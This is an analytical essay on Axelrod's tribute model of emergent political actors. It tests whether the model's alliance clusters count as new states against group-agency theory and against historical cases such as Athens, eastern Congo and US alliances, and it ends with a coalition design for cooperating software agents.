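This version also qualifies Axelrod's finding that starting wealth makes no difference in the long run. Walbert and colleagues found that the countries that started richest tended to gain the most. The United States always expanded when no strong alliance opposed it. Starting wealth varied little in Axelrod's runs, but some countries in this version began many times richer than their rivals.

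An alliance could defeat the largest steel producer. In the runs that began in 1980, Russia produced the most steel, but the United States and Japan were allies and were stronger together. When Russia demanded a high rate of tribute from them, they fought and Russia lost. At a low rate, with efficient decisions, a stable pattern of tribute formed early and every country grew. Most runs produced one dominant country, though some produced two rivals, often the United States and Russia.

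The table compares the main results of the base case with these later versions and with Axelrod's own test without contiguity:

| Base case | 10 actors, all in reach | 100 actors on a grid | 100 actors, all in reach | Real countries, fixed pacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters usually form | Dense commitments, clusters not counted | Yes, in the run shown | Dense clusters in the run shown, number not given | Not tested, since pacts are given at the start |
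| Upheaval usually continues | Not reported | Yes | Yes, with about 20 fights a year | No, most runs settle |
| Committed actors sometimes fight each other | Not reported | Yes, 86% of fights | Yes, 90% of fights | Ruled out between allies |
| Several actors can be rich at once | One tends to dominate | Yes, with a Gini index of 0.86 | Nobody stays rich, with a Gini index of 0.72 | Usually one leader, sometimes two |
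| Starting wealth makes no difference | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested | No, a large early lead usually helps |

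## Do the clusters really count as new actors?

After the five runs, Axelrod concluded that the clusters met his three criteria for new actors "to a high degree". He found no rebellion against the strongest member of a cluster and very little independent foreign policy. The strong protected the weak, members acted together against outsiders, and outsiders took this joint action into account.

Axelrod gives each finding in a sentence or two and provides no counts. We can also test his verdict by checking which findings could have come out differently under the model's rules. If the rules guarantee a result, we can't use it to judge whether a new actor has formed.

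### Why does nobody rebel?

Axelrod found no fights within a cluster against its strongest member. He stressed that this was "not built into the model's assumptions", since several members could have attacked the strongest one together.

In a cluster where everyone is fully committed to everyone else, they can't. Say the strongest member has a wealth of 5,000 and a member with 2,000 considers threatening it. The other members are 100% committed to both, so they all stay neutral, and the strongest member's vulnerability is negative:

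(2,000 − 5,000) / 2,000 = −1.5

An actor makes no demand in this situation, whatever the numbers, because the strongest member is by definition richer than any single challenger.

A rebel therefore needs allies who prefer it to the strongest member. Suppose two members with 2,500 each are 100% committed to the rebel but only 90% to the strongest, and contiguity allows them to join. The rebel's side now has a strength of 7,000 against 5,000, so it can make a demand. The strongest member would lose 1,750 by fighting and 250 by paying, so it pays and there is still no fight.

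An actor with 1,000 or more never refuses a demand, so demands on it never lead to a fight. Axelrod looked for fights, so he would have found none against a strongest member that rich, even if the rest of its cluster regularly ganged up on it and took its money.

Members of a fully committed cluster also cannot rebel by refusing to pay the strongest member once that member's wealth reaches 1,000. The target has no allies against it, and every target without allies pays a demander that strong.

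Unequal commitments do make refusal possible. For example, the strongest member might have 10,000 and threaten a member with 300. A third member, with 5,000, is 100% committed to the target and 90% to the strongest, so it helps the target. The target refuses to pay because it would lose only about 142 by fighting, with its ally bearing most of the damage. Axelrod is therefore right that the rules don't exclude every kind of revolt. Finding no revolts is some evidence of control if his count included refusals like this one, but he doesn't say whether it did.

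The weaker members are also too poor to revolt. If the strongest member has 10,000 and each of the others has less than 250, the others couldn't outweigh it even together. This part of Axelrod's result is a real finding, since no rule requires one member to become so much richer than the rest.

The loyalty of the poor members is more of an assumption. An actor that pays the same collector ten times, without fighting against it in between, becomes fully committed to it. Repeated extortion therefore makes revolt less likely in the model, although it is a common reason for revolt in real empires.

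Outside help could still make a rebellion possible. An outsider with some commitment to the rebel and none to the strongest member would join the rebel, much as France helped the American colonies against Britain. But when the ring has split into two clusters with no ties between them, no outsider has a reason to join.

### The program's own test for rebellion

The program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site includes an optional check for "potential rebellions", which Axelrod left switched off. The check reports a fight if the demander is 100% committed to the target and poorer than it.

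This definition is very narrow. A demander with a 90% commitment doesn't count, although 50% is enough to belong to a cluster. The check also ignores weak members that refuse to pay strong ones, and strong members that give in to rebels. Since rich targets always pay, it can only detect attacks on actors with less than 1,000. For example, it would detect an attack by a rebel with 500 and 400 units of help on a target with 800, because the target would lose 225 by fighting and so would refuse to pay.

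Axelrod doesn't say whether he used this check for his published finding.

Axelrod saw weaker members of a cluster fight each other, and he described these fights as "tolerated by the strongest". But the strongest member has no choice, because the rules keep it neutral and give it no way to order the others to stop. By Max Weber's definition, a state successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. A cluster has no such monopoly. On the grid of 100 actors, 86% of all fights were between actors at least 50% committed to each other.

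### Who makes foreign policy?

Axelrod wrote that members rarely had an independent foreign policy, and that when they did, their commitments dragged the strongest member into trouble. He seems to count only the cases that ended badly. Every member always has its own foreign policy, because each actor chooses its own targets when its turn comes. In a cluster of six, the strongest member gets only a sixth of the cluster's turns on average. The other five can use the cluster's strength in their own turns without needing anyone's approval.

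A member with a wealth of 200 might have a fully committed ally with 10,000. If the member threatens an outsider that has 600 and no allies, its side has a strength of 10,200 and the outsider pays 250. The poor member keeps all of the money, although its ally provided 98% of the strength behind the threat. The payment also creates a commitment between the outsider and the poor member, but not between the outsider and the ally.

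A commitment like this is the closest thing in the model to a treaty. Unlike the American states, members of a cluster are free to form such commitments with outsiders. In many of Axelrod's runs, one or two actors ended up belonging to both clusters.

### Members fight together but decide alone

Axelrod's findings on collective action are correct, but they add little to the finding that clusters exist. For example, if actor 9 had demanded tribute from actor 7 after population 2 split in two, each would have had the support of its whole cluster. This is because Axelrod defined clusters by their commitments, and commitments also decide who joins which side. The ring might not have divided so cleanly, but once it had, joint action against outsiders was automatic.

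The clusters lack a joint decision about whether to fight. Consider two poor neighbours on either side of a border, each with a rich ally that is fully committed to it. The first demands tribute from the second, and for simplicity nobody else takes part:

| Actor | Wealth before | Loss if they fight |
|---|---|---|
| Demander | 200 | 45 |
| Demander's ally | 10,000 | 2,255 |
| Target | 200 | 55 |
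| Target's ally | 9,000 | 2,495 |

The target would lose all its 200 by paying and only 55 by fighting, so it fights. The war destroys 4,850 units of wealth in a dispute over 200. The two actors who caused it owned about 2% of the wealth involved. The target's ally would have lost less by paying the 200 itself, but the rules don't let one actor pay for another.

Now suppose each pair were a single actor that pooled its wealth and followed the model's usual rule. The target pair would lose 2,550 by fighting and 250 by paying, so it would pay. More generally, a unified cluster with a total wealth of 1,000 or more would never refuse a demand, for the same reason that a single actor with that much never does, so two such clusters could never fight each other.

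The seven world wars in population 1 fail this test. Each side included at least one of the three richest actors on the ring, so each would have been far above the limit if it had acted as a single actor. The wars were possible only because a poor target counted only its own losses, not its allies'.

This test is stricter than Axelrod's, and real states do fight ruinous wars. But it shows that a cluster takes sides as a single actor would without making decisions as one, a distinction Axelrod's criteria don't make.

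Members also share the burden of dealing with outsiders very unevenly. In a cleanly divided ring, an outsider can reach only the members at the two ends of a cluster, because those further in are behind actors that won't let it through. In population 2, the end members were actors 4 and 7 in the smaller cluster and actors 3 and 8 in the larger one. The other members contribute nothing if a border member pays tribute, but they all have to fight if it refuses. When the two clusters are about equally strong, a border member refuses if its wealth is below about 1,000, so whether the clusters fight can depend on how wealthy that one member is.

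The strong protect the weak only within similar limits. The strongest member defends the others against outsiders, but it also usually takes the most from them. Charles Tilly compared state-making to organised crime for much the same reason, so this mixture of protection and robbery doesn't count against the model. A bigger problem is that the strongest member doesn't always protect the weak ones from each other.

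### Do outsiders recognise a cluster?

Axelrod argued that outsiders recognised the clusters because they foresaw that the members would act together and took this into account. He admitted that the model assumes everyone can work out the effect of current alliances. But he thought this short-term calculation amounted to long-term recognition because the clusters were stable.

But actors make the same calculation whether or not there is a cluster. For each possible target, the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site adds up the actors who would join each side, using a table of commitments between pairs. It never identifies which actors form a cluster. Axelrod did that himself when he analysed the results.

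In year 14 of population 1, actor 5 attacked actor 2 with the help of actors 3 and 4, which had only just begun to support it. Actor 2 took this loose alliance into account just as it would have a cluster that had existed for a century. We therefore can't use recognition in this sense to tell a new state from a temporary coalition.

When France recognised the United States in 1778, it signed treaties with the country as a whole, and Congress accepted obligations on behalf of all thirteen states. In the model, an outsider can't make any arrangement with a cluster. It can collect tribute from one member, but this doesn't commit the other members to anything, and one of them may threaten the outsider in the next turn.

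The argument from stability is also weak. Axelrod's first conclusion about the model was that things usually don't settle down, and he described the clusters in population 1 as still "emerging" more than 900 years into the simulation.

Recognition could be a real result in a version of the model where actors didn't know each other's commitments and had to learn from past fights who was likely to help whom. If actors made better predictions by thinking in terms of whole clusters than by keeping track of every pair, they would have a reason to treat a cluster as a unit.

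### What would make a cluster one agent?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about companies, courts and governments. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent needs a picture of how the world is, goals for how it should be, and the ability to act on both. A group can be an agent if it is organised so that it has these things as a whole. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a review of their book by the economist Robert Sugden, notes that how a group combines its members' judgements is central to their account.

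Combining judgements is harder than it sounds because of what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Imagine an alliance of three members who agree that they should go to war only if the enemy is weak and the cause is important:

| | Is the enemy weak? | Is the cause important? | Should we fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
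| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent, although each member's are consistent. Most members think the enemy is weak and most think the cause is important, yet most oppose the war. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives all members equal influence and treats all questions in the same way.

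A group can avoid the contradiction by choosing a different procedure. If the alliance votes only on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, it goes to war, even though two of its three members are opposed. If it votes only on the last question, it stays at peace. The same members with the same opinions reach a different decision under each procedure, so to know what such a group thinks, we need to know how it makes decisions as well as what its members think. This is one of List and Pettit's main reasons for treating some groups as agents in their own right.

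In the tribute model, two clusters with the same wealths, commitments and positions on the ring will respond to a demand in the same way, because they have no decision procedures that could differ. Each member calculates separately whether an enemy is weak and makes demands to enrich itself, so the cluster has no collective assessment of the enemy and no goals of its own.

It would be easy to add a simple procedure, such as giving the strongest member a veto over the others' demands and refusals. In the border dispute above, the demander's ally would have blocked the demand or, failing that, the target's ally would have made the target pay. This would look much more like an empire run from a core, which is what Axelrod set out to model. But if the modeller wrote the veto into the program, the government would no longer be emergent. The veto would support Axelrod's claim only if it developed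 out of the actors' dealings with each other.

Some critics of List and Pettit's account object that members may vote dishonestly to get the result they want. Member B opposes the war, so in a vote on the first two questions it could pretend to think that the enemy is strong. The majority would then agree that the enemy is strong, and there would be no war. On this view, the decision reflects a struggle between individuals, not the judgement of a group mind. If the critics are right, a parliament may not be a group agent either, and it matters less that the clusters fall short of the standard. Unlike the clusters, though, a parliament makes joint decisions that its members can try to manipulate.

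### Do the members know that they belong?

Nigel Gilbert, who co-edited the 1995 book that included Axelrod's chapter, described a kind of emergence special to human societies, which he called second-order emergence. People notice the groups that form around them, such as clubs, organisations and nations, and treat each other differently depending on who belongs. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi used the word "immergence" for a related process, in which a social pattern affects the minds of the people who produce it and changes what they do.

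Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, make this the difference between weak and strong emergence in simulations. Emergence is strong if the agents can witness the collective phenomenon that they are part of. (Philosophers often mean something more demanding by "strong", namely that the whole has causal powers that we can't reduce to those of its parts.)

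Their example is a traffic jam. Drivers can cause a jam without any of them seeing all of it. If an information system warns them about it, they can change their plans, which often reduces congestion. The jam then affects the drivers through their knowledge of it.

The actors in the tribute model know every commitment on the ring, so they are better informed than the drivers in the first case. But they know only about pairs, and an actor picks a side only by its own ties to the two opponents. Suppose actor 1 has a 60% commitment to actor 2, and 2 then loses its ties with all the other members of their cluster. Actor 1 still prefers 2 to any actor to which it is less committed, even though the two no longer share that cluster. Belonging to the same cluster makes no difference beyond their tie to each other.

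Clusters do affect their members in a weaker way. The pattern of commitments in one year determines who can threaten whom in the next, which in turn shapes later commitments. Dessalles and colleagues discuss such effects as "weak downward causation", a term from the philosopher Mark Bedau. For example, a poor member of a strong cluster is safer from outsiders than an equally poor actor without allies, even though it has no concept of the cluster.

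Second-order emergence would require the actors to detect the clusters and change their behaviour in response. They might stop demanding tribute from fellow members, or share the cost when a border member pays. The later model with real countries did forbid threats between allies, but the researchers wrote this rule in from the start.

According to Dessalles and colleagues, the sociologist Keith Sawyer found the same gap in many artificial societies, which show how individuals produce a social pattern but not how the pattern in turn affects them. His criticism is of the field in general, but it fits the tribute model well.

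Dessalles and colleagues also describe a test for emergence that depends on the observer. The designer describes a system's parts in one language, the observer describes its overall behaviour in another, and the link between the two must not be obvious to the observer. Axelrod describes his rules in terms of payments, fights and commitments between pairs of actors, and his results in terms of empires and rebellions. The division into two clusters passes the test for most first-time readers of the rules. The absence of rebellion passes only until a reader works out that fully committed members stay neutral and that rich targets always pay.

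### Don't real states fall short too?

Axelrod's best defence is that few real states would pass a strict version of his test. He pointed out that even the exceptions in the model resemble those in international affairs. From 1648, the princes of the Holy Roman Empire had the right to make alliances with foreign powers, provided the alliances were not directed against the Empire. In the eighteenth century, Austria and Prussia fought major wars against each other, although much of their land lay inside the Empire. Other governments still treated the Empire as a political actor. The United States also remained a state despite its civil war.

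Unity is also a matter of degree, and in some ways clusters are more united than an ordinary alliance. A member can't abandon an ally when helping becomes too expensive. A cluster can also survive the decline of its richest member, since commitments don't depend on wealth. During the world wars of population 1, actor 5 and its allies became more committed to each other even as actor 5 lost most of its wealth. A cluster therefore has some of the permanence that distinguishes a state from a powerful ruler's personal following.

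But a resemblance to real failures is not enough to show that the clusters are actors. Axelrod first lists imperial overstretch as an exception to central control and then uses it as evidence that the clusters behave like real states. If both successes and failures count in the clusters' favour, no result could count against them. To treat unity as a matter of degree, he would also need a scale, and he doesn't say how many civil wars or private foreign policies would be too many.

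The resemblance is also partly superficial, because a cluster makes no joint decisions that its members could obey or defy. When Britain went to war for a weaker ally, its government had discussed the matter and could have decided otherwise. Even the Holy Roman Empire had an assembly and courts that made joint decisions, though its princes often ignored them.

Different grades of unity therefore get different answers:

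| Grade of unity | What it requires | Do the clusters have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc | Members support each other against outsiders | Yes, if the clusters have no ties between them |
| Tribute empire | A dominant member protects the others and takes wealth from them | Often, though it can't always stop them from fighting each other |
| Confederation | Members make some decisions jointly, such as whether to go to war | No |
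| Federal state | A central authority can overrule members and make binding agreements for them | No |
| Self-aware group agent | The group has its own judgements and goals, and members act differently because they know they belong | No |

The model produces lasting blocs, many of which are also loose tribute empires. These blocs are more than coalitions for a single war, which is an achievement for a simulation that starts with ten unconnected actors. To count more fully as new actors, their members would have to develop a way of deciding together whether to fight.

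## Does the model fit how real alliances and empires formed?

There is good historical evidence that extortion can build states, some of the best of it from armed groups in eastern Congo. The evidence fits less well with two other parts of the model, that paying tribute builds loyalty and that weak allies drag strong ones into wars. Tribute helped Athens turn an alliance into an empire, but its allies kept rebelling. Researchers have found few cases in which a weak ally dragged the United States into a war.

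Axelrod mostly illustrated his rules with historical examples and didn't test them. The later version of the model that started from real countries didn't test them either, because it took those countries' alliances as given.

### Rulers as racketeers

Axelrod took the idea of "pay or else" from Charles Tilly. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that many governments run protection rackets by this standard. He thought this described the last few centuries of European history better than the idea of a social contract, or of armies selling protection to willing customers.

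Tilly divided what states do with organised violence into four activities:

- War making: defeating rivals outside their territory.
- State making: defeating rivals inside it.
- Protection: defeating the enemies of their supporters.
- Extraction: getting the means to do the other three.

In his idealised sequence, a lord wins enough wars to dominate a territory. Further wars require more soldiers, food and money, which the lord takes from the population. To do this, the lord has to crush or buy off local rivals, and creates tax offices, courts and police forces along the way, without anyone setting out to found a state.

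New actors also emerge without a plan in the tribute model, which includes extraction, war and some protection. But it has very little state making, in which a ruler disarms rivals inside his own territory. The Tudors did this when they broke up the private armies of England's great lords and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu began to do the same in France in the 1620s. In the model, the strongest member of a cluster can keep the others poor, but it can't take away their ability to start wars.

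In the model, collecting tribute also leaves no organisation behind. Tilly argued that, as a general rule, the more an activity cost, the more organisation it left. Prussia, for example, built an army to match those of larger neighbours and ended up with an immense bureaucracy. A demander in the model whose target pays receives the full amount at no cost, so it needs no tax office.

The model also gives targets no way to win better terms by fighting. Tilly argued that real rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies when ordinary people resisted vigorously.

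Tilly admitted that his essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". States were the first to collect statistics, so there is little data on places that didn't yet have a state.

### Armed groups and taxes in eastern Congo

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) got around this problem by studying a region where the state had lost control. His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages in eastern Congo and the 411 mines linked to them, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private and checked their answers against those of local history specialists. The data still depend on people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier.

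He wanted to know when armed groups become "stationary bandits", the economist Mancur Olson's term for bandits who settle in one place and tax it instead of robbing it and moving on. To test this, he used two sudden price rises. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 helped push the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 per kilogram. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money.

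The main calculation compares places with and without each mineral as prices change:

*Y*<sub>*jt*</sub> = *α*<sub>*j*</sub> + *β*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*<sub>c</sub> *C*<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>c*t*</sub> + *γ*<sub>g</sub> *G*<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>g*t*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*jt*</sub>

*Y* is 1 if an armed group took a particular action, such as taxing a mine's output, in place *j* in year *t*, and 0 if not. *C* and *G* mark the places that have coltan and gold, and the two *p* terms are the logarithms of the minerals' prices in the United States. US prices are more suitable than local ones, which armed groups can influence. *α* controls for lasting differences between places, *β* controls for anything that affected the whole region in a given year, and *ε* is the remaining error. The two *γ* terms measure how the groups responded to each price.

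A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which is hard to hide. When the coltan price rose, armed groups took control of mines, taxed the ore on its way out and offered protection. Doubling the price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations. A gold miner produces at most about 10 grams a day, which is easy to hide. When the gold price rose, the groups charged miners for work permits and settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money. Doubling the gold price raised the index of control and protection in these villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

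These results directly support one of Axelrod's assumptions, since the groups protected people whose income they could tax. They also show that his assumption that everyone knows how wealthy everyone else is matters, because the form of extortion in Congo depended on whether people could hide what they had.

Paying could also leave people better off. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which also taxed villages illegally. Groups with outside loyalties, such as those tied to foreign ethnic groups, brought no clear benefit. Protection can encourage people to work and invest. The tribute model can't show this because every actor gets the same harvest, protected or not.

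The evidence is less kind to the rule that payment creates commitment. The study covers 615 episodes in which a group controlled a village:

| Group in control | Share of episodes | Episodes in which households saw it as legitimate | Years in which it ran a tax administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 47% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 68% |
| Congolese army | 26% | 69% | 16% |
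| Outside groups | 37% | 17% | 68% |

The groups with the most organised taxes were the least popular, so payment alone was not enough to win loyalty. Violence is part of the reason, since outside groups carried out 60% of the recorded attacks on villages. In Axelrod's defence, commitment in the model means help in a fight, which people may give out of fear. But the model treats payments to a hated occupier and to a local militia the same way.

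A follow-up study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, *On the Ends of the State*, examined villages where a military operation had made regular taxation permanently impossible. The groups that had taxed and protected these villages then plundered them. Bandits therefore behave like rulers only while they expect to collect again. Axelrod's actors never look ahead, so an actor in a secure position takes a victim's last 20 units as readily as one about to lose its position.

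Congo is good evidence for Tilly's argument, but it covers only the first part of Axelrod's account. The villagers were subjects of the armed groups, whereas every actor in the model is a power with its own army. We need a different case to see such powers merge.

### How an alliance became the Athenian empire

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, a group of Greek cities asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. Historians call their alliance the Delian League. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. It first set the total payment at 460 talents, about 12 tonnes of silver. The treasury was on the island of Delos, where the members deliberated together as independent cities.

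These payments, whose Greek name is usually translated as "tribute", were at first closer to a subscription. Livius' *Delian League*, an online reference article, explains that Athens asked for less than the cities would have spent on their own defence. The alliance began with a common enemy, an agreement and a fair price, and coercion came later, whereas the first ties in the model come from extortion.

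Athens began coercing members of the Delian League when they tried to leave. Naxos was the first, in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled in 465 BC in a dispute over markets and a mine, and held out for almost three years. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Delian League, Part 2*, the defeated Thasos lost its fleet, its walls and the mine, and had to pay 30 talents a year.

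After losing an expeditionary force in Egypt, Athens moved the alliance's treasury to its citadel, and it later spent some of the money on the Parthenon. Sparta recognised Athens as the alliance's leader in a peace treaty in 446 BC. By then, Athens was calling its allies the cities it ruled.

The Athenian alliance in many ways resembled a cluster in Axelrod's model. Athens, the rich core, protected the other members and took payments that made it stronger. Thucydides blamed the allies for this because most of them preferred paying to serving. Their money built up the Athenian navy, and when they revolted they lacked the resources and experience for war.

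The model only partly captures how paying tribute made Greek cities dependent, because it treats wealth as both money and military strength. In the model, an actor that has paid tribute for a century can fight as soon as it has saved some harvests. A Greek city that had paid for a generation would have had to build ships and train crews first, so its dependence was much harder to reverse.

Athens also seems to have dealt with the weak first. In 428 BC, envoys from Mytilene, an Athenian ally that was about to revolt, asked Sparta for help. In Thucydides' version of their speech, they accuse Athens of leading the stronger allies against the weaker ones so that the strong would have no friends left when Athens turned on them. The envoys had good reason to make Athens look cunning. Something similar can happen in the model without any cunning, because actors target the weak and need the support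 of those in between to reach more distant targets.

The revolts are the clearest mismatch. Axelrod's simulations produced no fights against the strongest member of a cluster, but Naxos, Thasos, Samos, Byzantium and Mytilene all defied Athens. Thucydides says allies revolted mainly over unpaid tribute, missing ships and failure to serve, which Athens punished severely. Every payment in the model strengthens loyalty, but Athens's demands for payment weakened it.

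Rebels also had more to gain than the model allows. In the model, a target compares the cost of one payment with the cost of one fight, and even if it fights well, the demander can demand tribute again on its next turn. Naxos was fighting for independence, which would have ended all future payments and so could be worth a war against a much stronger enemy.

Athens could also give its allies orders. Thucydides reports that when Samos revolted in 440 BC, Athens sent ships to Chios and Lesbos to demand reinforcements. In Axelrod's model, the other members of a fully committed cluster would have stayed neutral.

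The common council and treasury mattered even as Athens took control of them. The Mytilenean envoys complained that the allies' votes had made Athenian expeditions look just, since independent cities would presumably not join an unjust war against their will. Because the members had pooled their money, whoever controlled the treasury controlled the force it paid for. In the model, each payment belongs to the collector from the start, so there is no common fund to take over.

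### Do weak allies drag strong states into war?

Athens mostly used its allies for its own purposes. Axelrod uses "imperial overstretch" for the opposite danger, that allies' quarrels ruin the leading power. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Paul Kennedy argued that great powers decline when their military burdens outgrow the economies that pay for them, often while rivals' economies grow faster. In the model, every actor has the same harvest, and commitments use up no wealth until a fight begins. The fall of actor 5 in population 1 therefore matches only the part of Kennedy's thesis about the burden of fighting other people's wars.

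Beckley (2015) tested that part for the United States in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*. He examined how far formal alliances had caused the country to take part in each of its military conflicts since 1948. The United States had more than 60 allies over those 65 years, but he found only five cases in which alliances may have done so, all of which also had other important causes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

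He also found at least four cases in which allies held the United States back, and seven in which it broke a commitment, restrained an ally or did both. American leaders wrote loopholes into treaties and ignored promises that had become too burdensome. When the country overreached, Beckley mainly blamed its own leaders for exaggerating threats and underestimating the toll of war.

The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who accepted the general finding but considered Vietnam a pretty big exception. The exception matters because counting cases gives a brief intervention the same weight as a disastrous war. Overstretch was also rare in Axelrod's runs, with one major collapse in five populations, so a small number of real cases doesn't by itself contradict his model.

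Another reply is that a fair test of the model would have to include informal partners, because commitment in the model comes from past payments and fights, not treaties. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reconsidering the U.S. Record on Its Alliances* (2021) reports that informal partners have been more likely than treaty allies to entangle the United States, and points out that South Vietnam had no treaty with it.

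The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the broader criticism that alliances make the United States likely to take on burdens it should avoid. Some of these burdens arise in peacetime, so a count of wars would not include them. They are also closer to what Kennedy had in mind.

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, reviewed the research for RAND, an American policy institute. They concluded that the United States entered wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait, partly out of concern for allies or for its reputation for keeping promises.

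Priebe and colleagues found no case of entrapment, in which an ally behaves aggressively because it counts on American support and the United States then has to fight for it. Entrapment happens easily in the model because a rich ally can't refuse to help. Real governments can refuse, and they can also agree in advance to help only under certain conditions. Priebe and colleagues note that states in such conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts.

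The American record shows that a strong state can have dozens of weak allies for decades without being drawn into most of their quarrels. Overstretch in the model depends on actors not having the choices that made this possible. The American record doesn't establish whether commitments ruined the Habsburgs or Britain.

### Axelrod's own examples

Axelrod illustrated three of his commitment rules with twentieth-century cases. For the rule that payers become committed to collectors, his example was the Latin American states that joined the Second World War after Pearl Harbor. Nine Central American and Caribbean countries, most of them heavily dependent on the United States, declared war within days. But Argentina waited until March 1945, and only Brazil and Mexico sent combat forces overseas. None of these countries was paying tribute in Axelrod's sense, and during the war the United States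 sent them military aid. The case shows that dependent states often follow a patron, but not that paying tribute makes them do so.

South Korea is a better example of how fighting together creates commitment. It signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1953 and later sent about 300,000 troops to Vietnam. However, both countries still faced North Korea, so a common enemy could explain their loyalty as well as a shared past could. The United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side in the Second World War but were rivals within a few years of defeating Germany.

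France and Germany after the First World War fit the rule that fighting reduces commitment, at least until 1945. They later reconciled, which is consistent with the rule because it allows commitment to recover, but they did so in a way that the model doesn't include.

Axelrod refers readers to his 1993 article with D. Scott Bennett for the effects of fighting together and fighting each other, but he cites no comparable evidence for the effects of tribute. This gap is serious because tribute creates the first ties in the base case, and the examples of Athens and Congo suggest that it can just as easily create resentment.

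### What would have to be added?

The model's most obvious omission is conquest, which Axelrod left out on purpose. Tilly, quoted by Sánchez de la Sierra, observed that most of the political units competing for power in Europe in 1500 disappeared over the next few centuries, many of them absorbed by others. Conquest changes how power grows, because an actor that took over three neighbours would receive their harvests as well as its own, or 80 units a year instead of 20, without making another demand.

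Institutions have a similar effect, because they turn occasional extortion into regular income. An actor in the model has to wait for a random turn to demand tribute. Athens, by contrast, stationed officials in allied cities to supervise payment and divided the league into five tax districts. In 2017, one Congolese armed group controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It took a census in each village and gave out tokens as proof of payment.

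That group also had an anthem, and its general invoked the ancestors of the local ethnic group. Armed groups ran propaganda campaigns in 41% of the episodes that Sánchez de la Sierra studied and held initiation rituals in 29%. Athens appealed to a shared Ionian ancestry, and the allies swore their oaths on an island sacred to the Ionian Greeks. In the model's base case, actors start with no commitments to each other and respond only to payments and fights. A modeller could represent kinship by giving some pairs a commitment at the start, but would have to add a separate rule for propaganda.

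Voluntary union would require the biggest change to the model. Under Axelrod's rules, commitment between two actors rises only when one pays the other to avoid an attack or when they fight a war on the same side. France and Germany had fought three major wars against each other in seventy years when, in 1951, they and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. Fear of the Soviet Union helped, but the two countries had not fought a war together against the Soviets, and neither had paid the other to avoid an attack.

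## How have engineers used the model to make software agents cooperate?

Computer scientists changed what a payment buys in the tribute model to get selfish programs to cooperate. Actors in Axelrod's model pay to avoid an attack, but in a version Juan Carlos Burguillo of the University of Vigo published in 2009, agents pay a leader for membership in a coalition whose members all cooperate with each other.

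Engineers are trying to solve a tragedy of the commons among software agents. If many programs download the same file at once, for example, every download slows down. *Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks* (Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2011) lists similar conflicts over radio frequencies and congested message traffic.

Burguillo modelled such conflicts with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game Axelrod had used in earlier work but not in the tribute model. Each agent has a place on a grid and plays against its neighbours in every round. Under the usual scoring, two cooperators get three points each and two defectors get one each.

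Salazar and colleagues describe three roles in Burguillo's design:

- An independent agent chooses its own moves, using a loose form of tit for tat. It tends to copy what most of its neighbours did in an earlier round.
- A member lets its leader choose its moves and pays the leader a percentage of its points as tax.
- A leader sets the tax. It makes all the members cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

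Agents change roles mainly by comparing their points with those of their neighbours:

| Role | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | It has the lowest score in its neighbourhood | Joins its best-scoring neighbour's coalition, or asks to form one |
| Independent | Its score is average and it is committed to its best-scoring neighbour | Does the same |
| Member | It has no link to the rest of its coalition | Leaves |
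| Member | Its score is good | Becomes more committed to its leader |
| Member | It has the lowest score, and its best-scoring neighbour is not its leader | Switches to that neighbour's coalition |
| Member | Its best-scoring neighbour is not its leader, and it has some commitment to that neighbour | Switches to that neighbour's coalition |
| Member | It has little commitment to its leader, and its best-scoring neighbour is independent | Leaves |

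Commitment here grows from good results under a leader, not from tribute and shared fights. Agents also make random changes with a probability of 5%. An independent agent may change its move, a leader may change its tax, and a member may leave.

### Why would an agent pay the tax?

An agent can gain from paying even though nobody threatens it. Suppose that everyone outside its coalition defects. A member then gets three points from each neighbour inside the coalition and one from each neighbour outside. If *q* is the share of its neighbours who are inside and *t* is the tax rate, its average score per neighbour after tax is

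(1 − *t*)(1 + 2*q*)

An independent agent surrounded by defectors gets one point per neighbour. If all its neighbours belong to the coalition, it therefore does better by joining at any tax below two-thirds. At a tax of 44%, at least 39% of its neighbours must be members for joining to be worthwhile. The agents don't calculate this, but copying successful neighbours can lead them to a similar choice.

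Burguillo's design also lets an unhappy member leave, and its leader then loses the income from that member. In Axelrod's model, an actor can't resign from its cluster, and being forced to pay tribute to another member makes it more committed.

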